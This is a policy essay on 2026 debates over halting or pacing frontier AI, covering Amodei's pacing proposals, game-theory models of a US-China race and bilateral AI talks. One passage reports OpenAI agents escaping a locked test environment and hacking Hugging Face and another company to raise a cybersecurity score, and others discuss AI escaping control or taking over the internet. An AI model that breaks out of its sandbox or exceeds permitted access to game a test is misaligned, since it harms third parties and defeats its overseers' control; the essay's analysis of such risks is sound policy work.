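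A machine learning researcher may well have more effect by doing safety research than by campaigning for a treaty. Two governments will decide whether there is a treaty, and one more engineer asking for it is unlikely to affect them. The same engineer might develop a safety method that a company starts using next year. Karnofsky describes a similar case at Anthropic, where researchers built classifiers that block attempts to trick its models into helping with weapons. Getting the classifiers into use took cooperation from many teams, and he thinks it happened largely because the company had publicly committed to the goal. He isn't sure the project deserved so much effort, but it shows that people inside a company can change what it does without help from a government.

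This argument is about who should do what, and people can accept it and still want a halt. Karnofsky wanted one in 2023 but didn't make it his own priority, and wrote that at least someone should be trying. Carlsmith thinks promoting restraint deserves serious effort and objects only to people who want the whole AI safety community to drop technical research for it. The argument also becomes weaker as more people follow it. If nearly everyone worried about AI went into research, the next person to take up diplomacy would probably find plenty of useful work that nobody else was doing.

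A good deal depends on whether small improvements in safety help at all. Karnofsky rejects what he calls a "logistic success curve", on which disaster is nearly certain unless safety measures become dramatically better. A standard curve of this kind is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - x_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, $x$ is how good the world's safety efforts are, and $x_0$ is the level at which the odds are even. If the world is five units short of $x_0$, improving by one unit raises the chance of survival from about 0.7% to 1.8%. The same improvement near the middle of the curve, from half a unit below $x_0$ to half a unit above, raises it from about 38% to 62%.

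Someone who thinks the world is at the bottom of that curve will want something that could move it a long way, and a halt is one of the few candidates. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to see it roughly this way. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 blog post that says both men believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. Karnofsky thinks each modest improvement reduces the risk somewhat, so it makes sense for him to look for such improvements. Carlsmith grants that if humanity survives only in futures with a ban lasting several decades, people should concentrate on getting the ban, but he doesn't think anyone should be confident that those are the only futures in which it survives.

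### Greenblatt's plans for different amounts of political will

Greenblatt's four plans fit this view because they don't require researchers to count on one political future. Carlsmith's and Karnofsky's essays help show what researchers could do with the time each plan would give them.

Under Plan A, an international agreement would give researchers ten years. They could study each generation of AI properly before anyone built the next, and people could do much of the work themselves. Companies would also have time to protect their models from theft by foreign governments. Karnofsky thinks they cannot do this soon without a pause or a comparable slowdown. Ten years would probably be too short for the plan favoured by Yudkowsky and Soares, which relies on biologically enhancing human intelligence, because Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade.

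Plan B has no such agreement, but the American government helps its companies stay ahead, which gives them a year or a few years to spend on safety. Human researchers are too few and too slow to do everything in that time, so AI systems would have to do much of the work. The most urgent research would therefore be on whether those systems can be trusted to do it. Security would matter more too, because a stolen model could eliminate the lead that provides the extra time.

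In Plan C, the government does little and the leading company is willing to use its own lead, which may be only months. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" and points out that the company gets only as much time as it is ahead. That would leave little time for new science, so researchers would need to have tested their methods beforehand and know which to use first.

Under Plan D, the leading company won't give up much of its lead either. Its small safety team has to persuade busy colleagues to cooperate, so it would look for protections that need few resources and don't delay products. This is close to Karnofsky's aim of getting the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". The team could fix many small security weaknesses, though it couldn't make a model secure against foreign spies. It could also monitor AI systems for bad behaviour without first solving the problem of the systems'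 goals.

Work of that kind would still be useful if politics improved. Karnofsky hoped that if governments became serious about AI, they would treat the companies' voluntary measures as a minimum and go further, and that otherwise the measures would at least be better than nothing. Greenblatt's scheme also puts an international agreement at the top, as Plan A, so a person could work full-time on Plan D and still support Plan A. Halt advocates reply that planning for low political will helps keep it low, because governments have less reason to attempt a treaty that even the people most worried about AI have given up on.

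## The case for a limited slowdown and for preparing to stop

A third group, between those who advocate a halt and those who prescribe research, wants to slow frontier development by a limited amount and build the means to stop it. In 2026 this position gained more support inside the AI industry than either of the others.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Automated AI development is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems.

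SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies. Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories include Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to start a rival.

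The signatories wanted the tools for a slowdown to exist in case one "ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to stop, or to slow down yet. OpenAI backed the letter as a company and said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Mowshowitz quotes that statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and argues that governments and companies will be too late if they leave the groundwork until they need it.

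Barnett and Scher make much the same argument for their off switch, but they hope governments will use it. The letter was easy to sign because even people who hoped such a switch would never be used could support it. The more than 1,300 signatures are good evidence that people who build these systems worry about the pace of development, but they don't show how many would accept a slowdown that hurt their own employer.

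A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the world might have to pace AI so that society had time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

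### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had become good enough at building AI that progress had been drastically faster since about the summer. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

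His first step is for every frontier company to let outside evaluators work inside it, with access close to an employee's, and check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can easily break antitrust law.

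The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes several levels of ambition. The lowest is a ban on certain dangerous uses. The next is tests for acute risks and a global standards body, followed by a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. The highest is a broad agreement to limit the overall rate of development. Amodei thinks this would be much harder to get because the incentive to break it could be enormous. He would want any agreement to have strong verification, or to be narrow enough that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage.

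Altman agreed within days that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. President Trump and Beijing rejected the idea.

None of the three executives said how much slower they were willing to go. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express), the policy writer Aditya Sinha says their endorsements required no sacrifice. That is a little unfair to Altman, who took on the first step, but it seems fair to Musk, since Sinha also reports that the head of Musk's AI company was one of three people who had phoned Trump in August to block a proposed self-regulator for the industry.

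### What Amodei changed his mind about

According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, Amodei advised democracies in January to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By September he thought such care was not enough and that companies also had to hold back capabilities.

He did not concede that the people who called for a pause in 2023 were right at the time. He thinks they had no good plan for the extra time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. He compared studying them for alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is reasonable for alignment research but weaker for treaties, because governments could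 have used three more years to negotiate and to develop inspection methods whatever the models were like.

Amodei (2026) had ruled out a halt in January, and his view had barely changed by 30 November, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In it, he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that people could build AI safely.

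Only the first of those reasons concerns whether a halt is politically possible, and a halt that included China would largely answer it. The other two would apply even if every government were ready to sign. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that bound all the relevant parties, and suspects the answer is no. If so, Amodei's disagreement with the halt advocates is as much about the technology as about whether states would agree to a halt.

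### How much time the lead allows

Amodei accepts that his proposal should not slow American companies by more than their lead over China. Beyond that point, he argues, Chinese projects could move ahead, which he considers a serious danger to national security. Anthropic has argued that authoritarian governments would then shape the rules for AI and use the best models for large-scale repression.

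The limit is stricter than it may look. Suppose American companies are $L$ months ahead, and they slow to a fraction $r$ of their old speed while Chinese companies continue at that old speed. The Chinese companies draw level after

$$T = \frac{L}{1-r}$$

months. By then the Americans are $(1-r)T$ months behind where they would otherwise have been, and that is exactly $L$. They can slow a lot for a short time or a little for a long time, but the total delay before China catches up is always equal to the lead.

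Amodei wrote in his November essay that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A year earlier, Scher and colleagues had estimated the lead at about six months. The year or two that Amodei hopes for would therefore use up the whole lead at best, and would probably exceed it.

A wider lead over China could give Amodei more time. He wants the United States and its allies to refuse to sell China powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling, remote use of foreign data centres and the theft of models. He thinks this could widen the lead over the next three to five years. Some of the benefit might come sooner, but the disaster he describes could be six to twelve months away.

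The calculation also assumes that Chinese companies would keep up their speed without American models to learn from, which they may not. Amodei wants to suppress distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. A company that depends on distillation would slow down when the leader did. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says, partly because he doubts that China would push the frontier far by itself.

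There is no settled way to measure the lead, either. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities count, how far ahead a country has to be, and for how long. Kumari cites a White House figure that the United States has 74% of the world's compute, but also data suggesting that some Chinese models can do about three-quarters of the engineering tasks in one sample for a fifth of the price. An official might therefore approve a long slowdown based on compute but none based on cost. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier itself, though he still preferred pacing to a pause.

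The lead limits how long a slowdown can last only if one side slows down alone. Kokotajlo's plan can spread development over a decade or so because the Chinese government also intervenes. Without China's participation, pacing is roughly Greenblatt's Plan B.

### The companies' own pauses

AI companies held back some of their own work in 2026. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work, with more than a hundred others to follow, and kept small research projects going. It is also testing a rule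 that bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping to improve its successors for its first 14 days.

A developer can evidently stop an important project, give its staff other work and start again. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that both companies went on releasing frontier models in the autumn. The delay did not obviously frighten investors either. Anthropic had gone public that month, and its shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay, although one day of volatile early trading is weak evidence that shareholders would accept a year-long delay.

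The pauses show little about what states can do. A chief executive who pauses a training run can see his own computers, doesn't have to trust anybody, and can change his mind a week later. A government that joined a halt would have to stop companies that wanted to continue, check on data centres in a rival country, and keep this up for years. The pauses also did not test Amodei's limit, because other American companies carried on. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, so the country's lead did not depend on Anthropic.

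Six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, have had access to new models at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz says AI companies have not shown evaluators everything an employee would see, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Sinha objects that bank examiners, whom Amodei takes as his model, work for the regulator, while these evaluators are there at the company's invitation.

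A law could fix that, and Amodei now wants one. The law he outlined in November would let American authorities block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Such a law would let the United States slow or stop AI development at home, which is a large part of what Barnett and Scher mean by an off switch. Congress has not passed one, and Trump could veto it.

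### Too slow for some and too fast for others

Halt advocates object that such a slowdown cannot last long enough. Barnett and Scher think the research needed to continue safely could take decades, and no estimate of the American lead is nearly that long. Miotti's objection, that superintelligence would be no safer if it arrived later, would apply even to a much longer slowdown. Safety experts and members of Congress criticised the November proposals in similar terms, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar, who has proposed with Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, replied to Amodei that AI "too powerful for humans to control" needed a ban.

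The strength of this objection depends on what researchers could do with a year. Amodei thinks they could do a great deal because they have misbehaving models to study and AI to help them. If he is wrong, the United States would have used up its lead over China and would still face the same danger.

Opponents of any slowdown think the lead is too valuable to give up any of it. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, argues that the two leading companies need nobody's permission to slow down, and that the threat of lawsuits already gives them a reason to be careful. Sinha answers that OpenAI's agents attacked companies that were not its customers, so customers could not have punished it by leaving, and that courts act only after the damage is done. Sacks's first point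 is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic and OpenAI could slow further tomorrow. But each would lose ground to the other and to Google, which the second of Amodei's steps is meant to prevent.

### Asking China to cooperate while withholding chips

Amodei wants China's help with the third step, but he also wants to keep it from getting the hardware it would need to catch up. In a January interview, he called selling China advanced chips "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports. The September essay repeated his demand to restrict China's access to hardware, and Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) describes China's negative reaction.

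The two aims are compatible in principle. Washington might restrict chips in case Beijing refuses to cooperate, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms limits without selling each other weapons. But a Chinese official who reads that America should slow down only as far as its lead allows, and should widen that lead in the meantime, has little reason to think the slowdown is meant to benefit China too.

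Sinha makes the point with a model of a two-player race, developed by researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its outcomes, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake. He says that in the model this situation ends if the follower comes to fear catastrophe more, but not if its chip supply is cut. He notes that Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information with Beijing about accidents.

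The draft agreement instead offers chips to countries that join. Amodei could in principle make a similar offer, relaxing the restrictions in return for limits that inspectors could check. But the chips would help China close the gap, and if China then broke the agreement, the United States would have a smaller lead and so less room to slow down.

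## Whether a halt would serve both the United States and China

The most familiar argument that a halt is impossible is that the United States and China would each gain by going ahead, whatever the other did. People who make this argument often grant that both countries would be better off if both stopped. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took this view in 2024, in a passage that the 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reproduces. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". In his view, governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good, so both would be strongly tempted to break out of a treaty.

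### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each does better by betraying the other, so both talk and both end up worse off than if neither had. If the AI race works this way, the United States and China would each do better by breaking a promise to stop, so neither could rely on the other's promise.

Carlsmith thinks the situation is closer to a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable because neither side can do better by changing course alone. A government that was sure its rival would hold back would have no reason to cheat.

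Which game two countries are in depends on whether a government would gain more by building superintelligence while its rival has stopped or by stopping too.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose a mutual halt is worth 5 to each country. A country that builds superintelligence first gets 10 if the system is safe, and the loser gets minus 10. A catastrophe costs everyone 90. If a leader puts the chance of catastrophe at $p$, building against a rival that has halted is worth

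$$10(1-p) - 90p = 10 - 100p$$

The table gives the value of each outcome to one country, and $p$ is the probability that building frontier AI ends in catastrophe. If the rival halts, building is worth $10 - 100p$, which is more than the 5 from a joint halt only if $p$ is below 5%. If the rival is building, halting is worth $-10 - 80p$ and racing is worth $-90p$, assuming each country is equally likely to win.

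| Believed chance of catastrophe | Both halt | It builds alone | Only the rival builds | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 8 | −11.6 | −1.8 |
| 10% | 5 | 0 | −18 | −9 |

If leaders put the risk at 2%, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If leaders put it at 10%, each country does better by halting if the other halts (5 against 0) and by racing if the other races (−9 against −18), so they are in a stag hunt. The technology and the stakes are the same in both rows, and only the leaders' beliefs differ.

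A halt would serve both countries only if both governments hold the more worried belief, as Carlsmith warned. Trust also matters, because a leader who puts the risk at 10% should halt only if the chance that the rival has really stopped is above 9/14, or about 64%.

### How much fear it takes

Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety quoted in the same post, thinks leaders would need to be much more afraid than that. He argues that cooperation makes no sense unless they put the chance of doom "well north of 50%", because, unlike in a nuclear war, nobody can retaliate once a rival's superintelligence is working.

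*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* replies that 50% is the right threshold only if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The invented numbers above produce a lower threshold than this rule does because they assign some value to a mutual halt. The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't answer Ash's point about retaliation, which means that a government has to discover cheating before the cheater finishes.

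One reader of the post also objected that the people who decide are individuals, and an ageing leader might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Elections can also separate a leader's interests from the country's, since a president who faces voters in two years may care little about a danger ten years away.

The worry that rivals will cut corners has an older formal basis. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that each have some level of capability and choose how much safety to give up for speed. The winning team causes a disaster with a probability equal to the safety it gave up. If no team knows how capable anyone is, the chance of disaster is

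$$1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$$

as long as this is above zero. Here $n$ is the number of teams, $\mu$ is how much capability matters compared with risk-taking, and $e$ is enmity, which runs from 0 for teams that don't care who wins to 1 for teams that find losing as bad as a disaster. With $\mu = 1$ and full enmity, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five produce 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much, the danger disappears.

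In the model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if the two bitter rivals can see each other's capability. Inspectors who told each government how capable the other's AI was might therefore make a race more dangerous, though inspectors who confirmed only that both had stopped would not. But Armstrong and colleagues did not give their teams the option of stopping, and they assumed that a disaster would be no worse than victory by the most hated rival, whereas halt advocates think it would be far worse.

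### The argument of "The Manhattan Trap"

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race to superintelligence using assumptions usually made by people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and say that three dangers follow.

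The first is war, because China might attack the data centres of an American project if it believed the project was about to make Chinese nuclear weapons useless. Washington could avoid this only if Beijing did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. If Beijing did not understand the stakes, there would be no race to win, and a project of that size would be very hard to hide. If Beijing thought it could win, the race would be too close for anyone to spare time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

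The second danger is losing control. A system that could defeat every army would be an extreme threat if it escaped its makers. Progress would probably have to be very fast for one country to get that far ahead before others could copy or stop it, and that speed would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. The third danger is to American democracy, because whoever controlled such a system would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over China.

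Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for a stag hunt, and say that verification could therefore be far from perfect. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (reading their table in the way that fits their definition). With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is more than one in nine. The invented numbers in the previous example required a 64% chance, mainly because they make stopping alone much worse. So whether imperfect verification is enough depends on how badly a government thinks it would fare under a rival's superintelligence, and people who favour racing tend to think it would fare very badly.

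Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational state would race. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it builds. A treaty would have to reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

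The argument against racing works best on people who expect AI to give one country a sudden and decisive advantage. An official who expects AI to gradually strengthen the economy and the army has less to fear from a race, but would also see less reason to join a halt. Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence might not give anyone a decisive advantage in that case.

### Models that allow both games

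Other researchers have tried to say when the race is one game and when it is the other. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, let two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. Coming first is worth $A$ and coming second $B$. A country that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability $x$, and acceleration by either country costs both of them $c$ in added risk. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if

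$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

and otherwise in a game where mutual caution is also stable. In a version with repeated decisions, caution is easier to keep up if it earns good returns in the meantime. That counts against a halt compared with pacing, since companies under a halt could sell existing AI but not better AI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

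*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, presents the KU Leuven model that Sinha used against Amodei. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If two bitter rivals are evenly matched and fairly sure superintelligence is possible, the model implies that a mutual pause becomes stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, each rival would pause even if the other raced. This is encouraging for halt advocates, who would put the ratio much higher.

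But the word "pause" is misleading here, because in the formulas, when both countries pause, one still wins and builds superintelligence with no risk of catastrophe. The RAND report likewise assumes that someone will build the technology. Both models therefore compare careful with careless development, which makes them better evidence about pacing than about a halt. In a real halt nobody would build superintelligence, so a government that badly wants what it could do would have to give that up.

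### Why a halt might have a clock

Governments that want to halt still need time to react if the other side cheats. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) estimates how much time they would have and explains why it would shrink. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is the sole author of the November 2026 preprint and used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft.

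Gan starts with a leader and a follower. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader. In the main example it is six months behind, and about 81% of its progress at first comes from diffusion. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn from it as the gap closes, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. With constant research speeds, it catches up after

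$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months, where $G$ is the gap, $a$ is the speed of the follower's own research and $\delta$ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Gan's fuller version, in which research speeds up, gives 12 months in the example, twice the original lead.

If both countries halt, the gap between them stays the same unless one of them cheats. If the follower secretly starts again, the leader has 12 months to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it. Gan calls this period the response window.

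The window gets shorter because Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the halt, doubling their compute every six months. A secret project that starts later has more compute, so it covers the same gap faster. The window is 8.6 months after one year of compliance and 5.7 months after two. A government watching only the gap between the two countries' official systems would see no change.

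Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if the halt holds, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. If monitoring exposes the cheating in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure within the window reaches about 32%. As the window shrinks, maintaining that chance requires more intensive and expensive monitoring. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from a halt over a race. At the cost Gan assumes, the required spending reaches that limit at month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months. After that, at least one government would prefer no agreement.

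The exact date means little because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring cost for illustration. Halving that cost extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation ends at month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

Deterrence here also means only that a government should expect to lose more than it gains by cheating. A government that tried anyway would succeed about two times in three. That risk might be tolerable in a trade agreement, but someone who thinks a single success could kill everyone would hardly accept it.

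Several assumptions matter more than the date. Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants to cheat if it can get away with it. In a stag hunt, neither would want to, and inspectors would only have to reassure each side that the other was complying, which might take less monitoring. Gan also treats being overtaken as losing, although in the main example a leader that waits out the full three-year pause still reaches the most advanced systems first. Finally, Gan assumes that a secret project can use the follower's growing compute. Under the draft agreement, new chips would go into monitored facilities, so a cheat would have to rely on hidden ones. If inspectors could find most of those, the date would probably come later.

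Halt advocates would find it harder to dismiss a version of Gan's model with much higher risks, in which the chance of catastrophe in a race is about 80%. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after catching a cheat, so the threat to restart does not deter cheating. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. Leaders who feared a race as much as Yudkowsky and Soares want them to would therefore need some penalty for cheating other than rejoining the race.

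### How far ahead the United States is

The main example uses a six-month lead, the midpoint of the four-to-eight-month range that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, which offered the range as a judgement for a scenario. Scher and colleagues and Amodei also relied on judgement for their estimates, which run from six to twelve months.

These differences could determine whether an agreement can begin. If the follower gets nothing from diffusion, Gan finds that an agreement can start only if the lead is at least 11.6 months against a rival with equal compute, 7.3 months against one with half as much, and 4.9 months against one with a quarter. If the United States has 74% of the world's compute, according to the White House figure, China has at most about a third as much. Putting that ratio into Gan's formula gives a minimum lead of about six months, which is close to the low estimates. With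 a lead that small, an agreement would expire almost at once unless monitoring were cheaper than Gan assumes.

A larger lead gives the United States more time to respond, but it could also make American leaders less interested in a halt. In the invented example, a government that was sure of winning would value an open race at $10 - 100p$, where $p$ is the chance of catastrophe. At 2% the race would be worth 8, so the government would prefer it to a mutual halt worth 5. At 10% the race would be worth 0, and even this government would prefer the halt.

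A halt that gave both countries equal standing would most benefit the country that expected to lose the race, but China would gain much less from one that preserved American superiority. Gan assumes that a halt leaves each country with the share of control it could expect from a race. In that model, raising the leader's share from 50% to 60%, with the response window unchanged, moves the end of cooperation from month 18.9 to month 2.9, because the follower has less to lose by cheating. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, a larger lead also makes the laggard less willing to pause. If the leader has about an 88% chance of winning, the laggard will join a mutual pause only if it thinks catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times when the two are level.

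Amodei's plan to widen the US lead would therefore give the United States more time to detect Chinese cheating on a later treaty, but it might also give China more reason to cheat. In Gan's main example, halving diffusion would add 2.9 months to the time China needed to catch up, and halving the growth of China's research capacity would add 1.3 months.

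## What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed

American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023. They have agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command, to set up a channel for reporting accidents and, according to the American side, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Nothing they have announced would limit how capable either country's AI becomes. Advocates of a halt can still take some encouragement from how quickly the talks moved once both governments were alarmed.

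### Woodside, Geneva and the nuclear statement

The first high-level talks took place in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting a hotline for AI emergencies. A hotline would have required little of either side, yet the two governments took almost three years to agree on one. That delay is a bad sign for a treaty with fifteen articles and inspectors.

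A large American delegation went to Geneva in 2024 to discuss topics that included AI escaping human control. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates treated this as an academic worry and quickly turned the conversation to export controls, the American rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

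Americans who dealt with China at the time disagree about why the delegates were so uninterested. Sullivan thinks Chinese leaders were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match people at every intellectual task, and cared more about putting existing AI to use in industry. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts this. He thinks China is behind because it could not keep up, and he points to Chinese laboratory heads who complain about a lack of computing power.

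If Sullivan is right, China would give up little that it wants by agreeing to a halt, but its leaders would see the danger as America's problem to fix. If Remler is right, China has the same goal as the United States, and a halt would leave it in second place. Either way, the Chinese delegates in Geneva showed no sign of the fear that Yudkowsky and Soares think would make a government stop.

In November 2024, in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal", since it showed that the two countries could reach an agreement on AI. But the agreement covered only one use, and it was probably easy to make because neither government wants a machine deciding whether to start a nuclear war. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks and found it uninterested.

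### Claude Mythos and the return to talks

The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel. Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said even then that American policymakers gave "almost no support" to formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

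Trump and Xi nevertheless discussed an official dialogue when they met in Beijing in May. They did not formalise it then, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, but they had by September. So one model, Mythos, helped make an uninterested administration willing within weeks, which supports the halt advocates' claim that fear can move governments fast. However, officials mainly feared what hackers might do with Mythos, and a government with that fear may want a better model for its own defence as well as a phone line to its rival.

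The two sides also explained the talks in opposite ways. In June the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who helps run AI policy and leads on economic relations with China, said that China was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead. Guancha's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), a hostile Chinese account of the speech, adds that he ranked China getting ahead as a bigger risk than safety or unemployment. A month later, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators were arguing that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was pulling ahead. Negotiators who think the other side is talking because it is weak have a reason to keep racing and wait for better terms.

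In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), some former American officials argue that safety talks could have a different benefit, giving Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a sensible reason to talk, but it doesn't require either government to want restraint, and it may make Chinese officials more careful about what they reveal.

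### The September dialogue and incident channel

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The seventh item in China's list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers AI. Under it, the two countries would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The item does not mention limits on AI development.

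The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House called the same arrangement the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, so the dialogue is not specifically about the superhuman systems that halt advocates want to ban. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the Chinese text still says AI. Anyone drafting a treaty on superintelligence would have to resolve this disagreement first.

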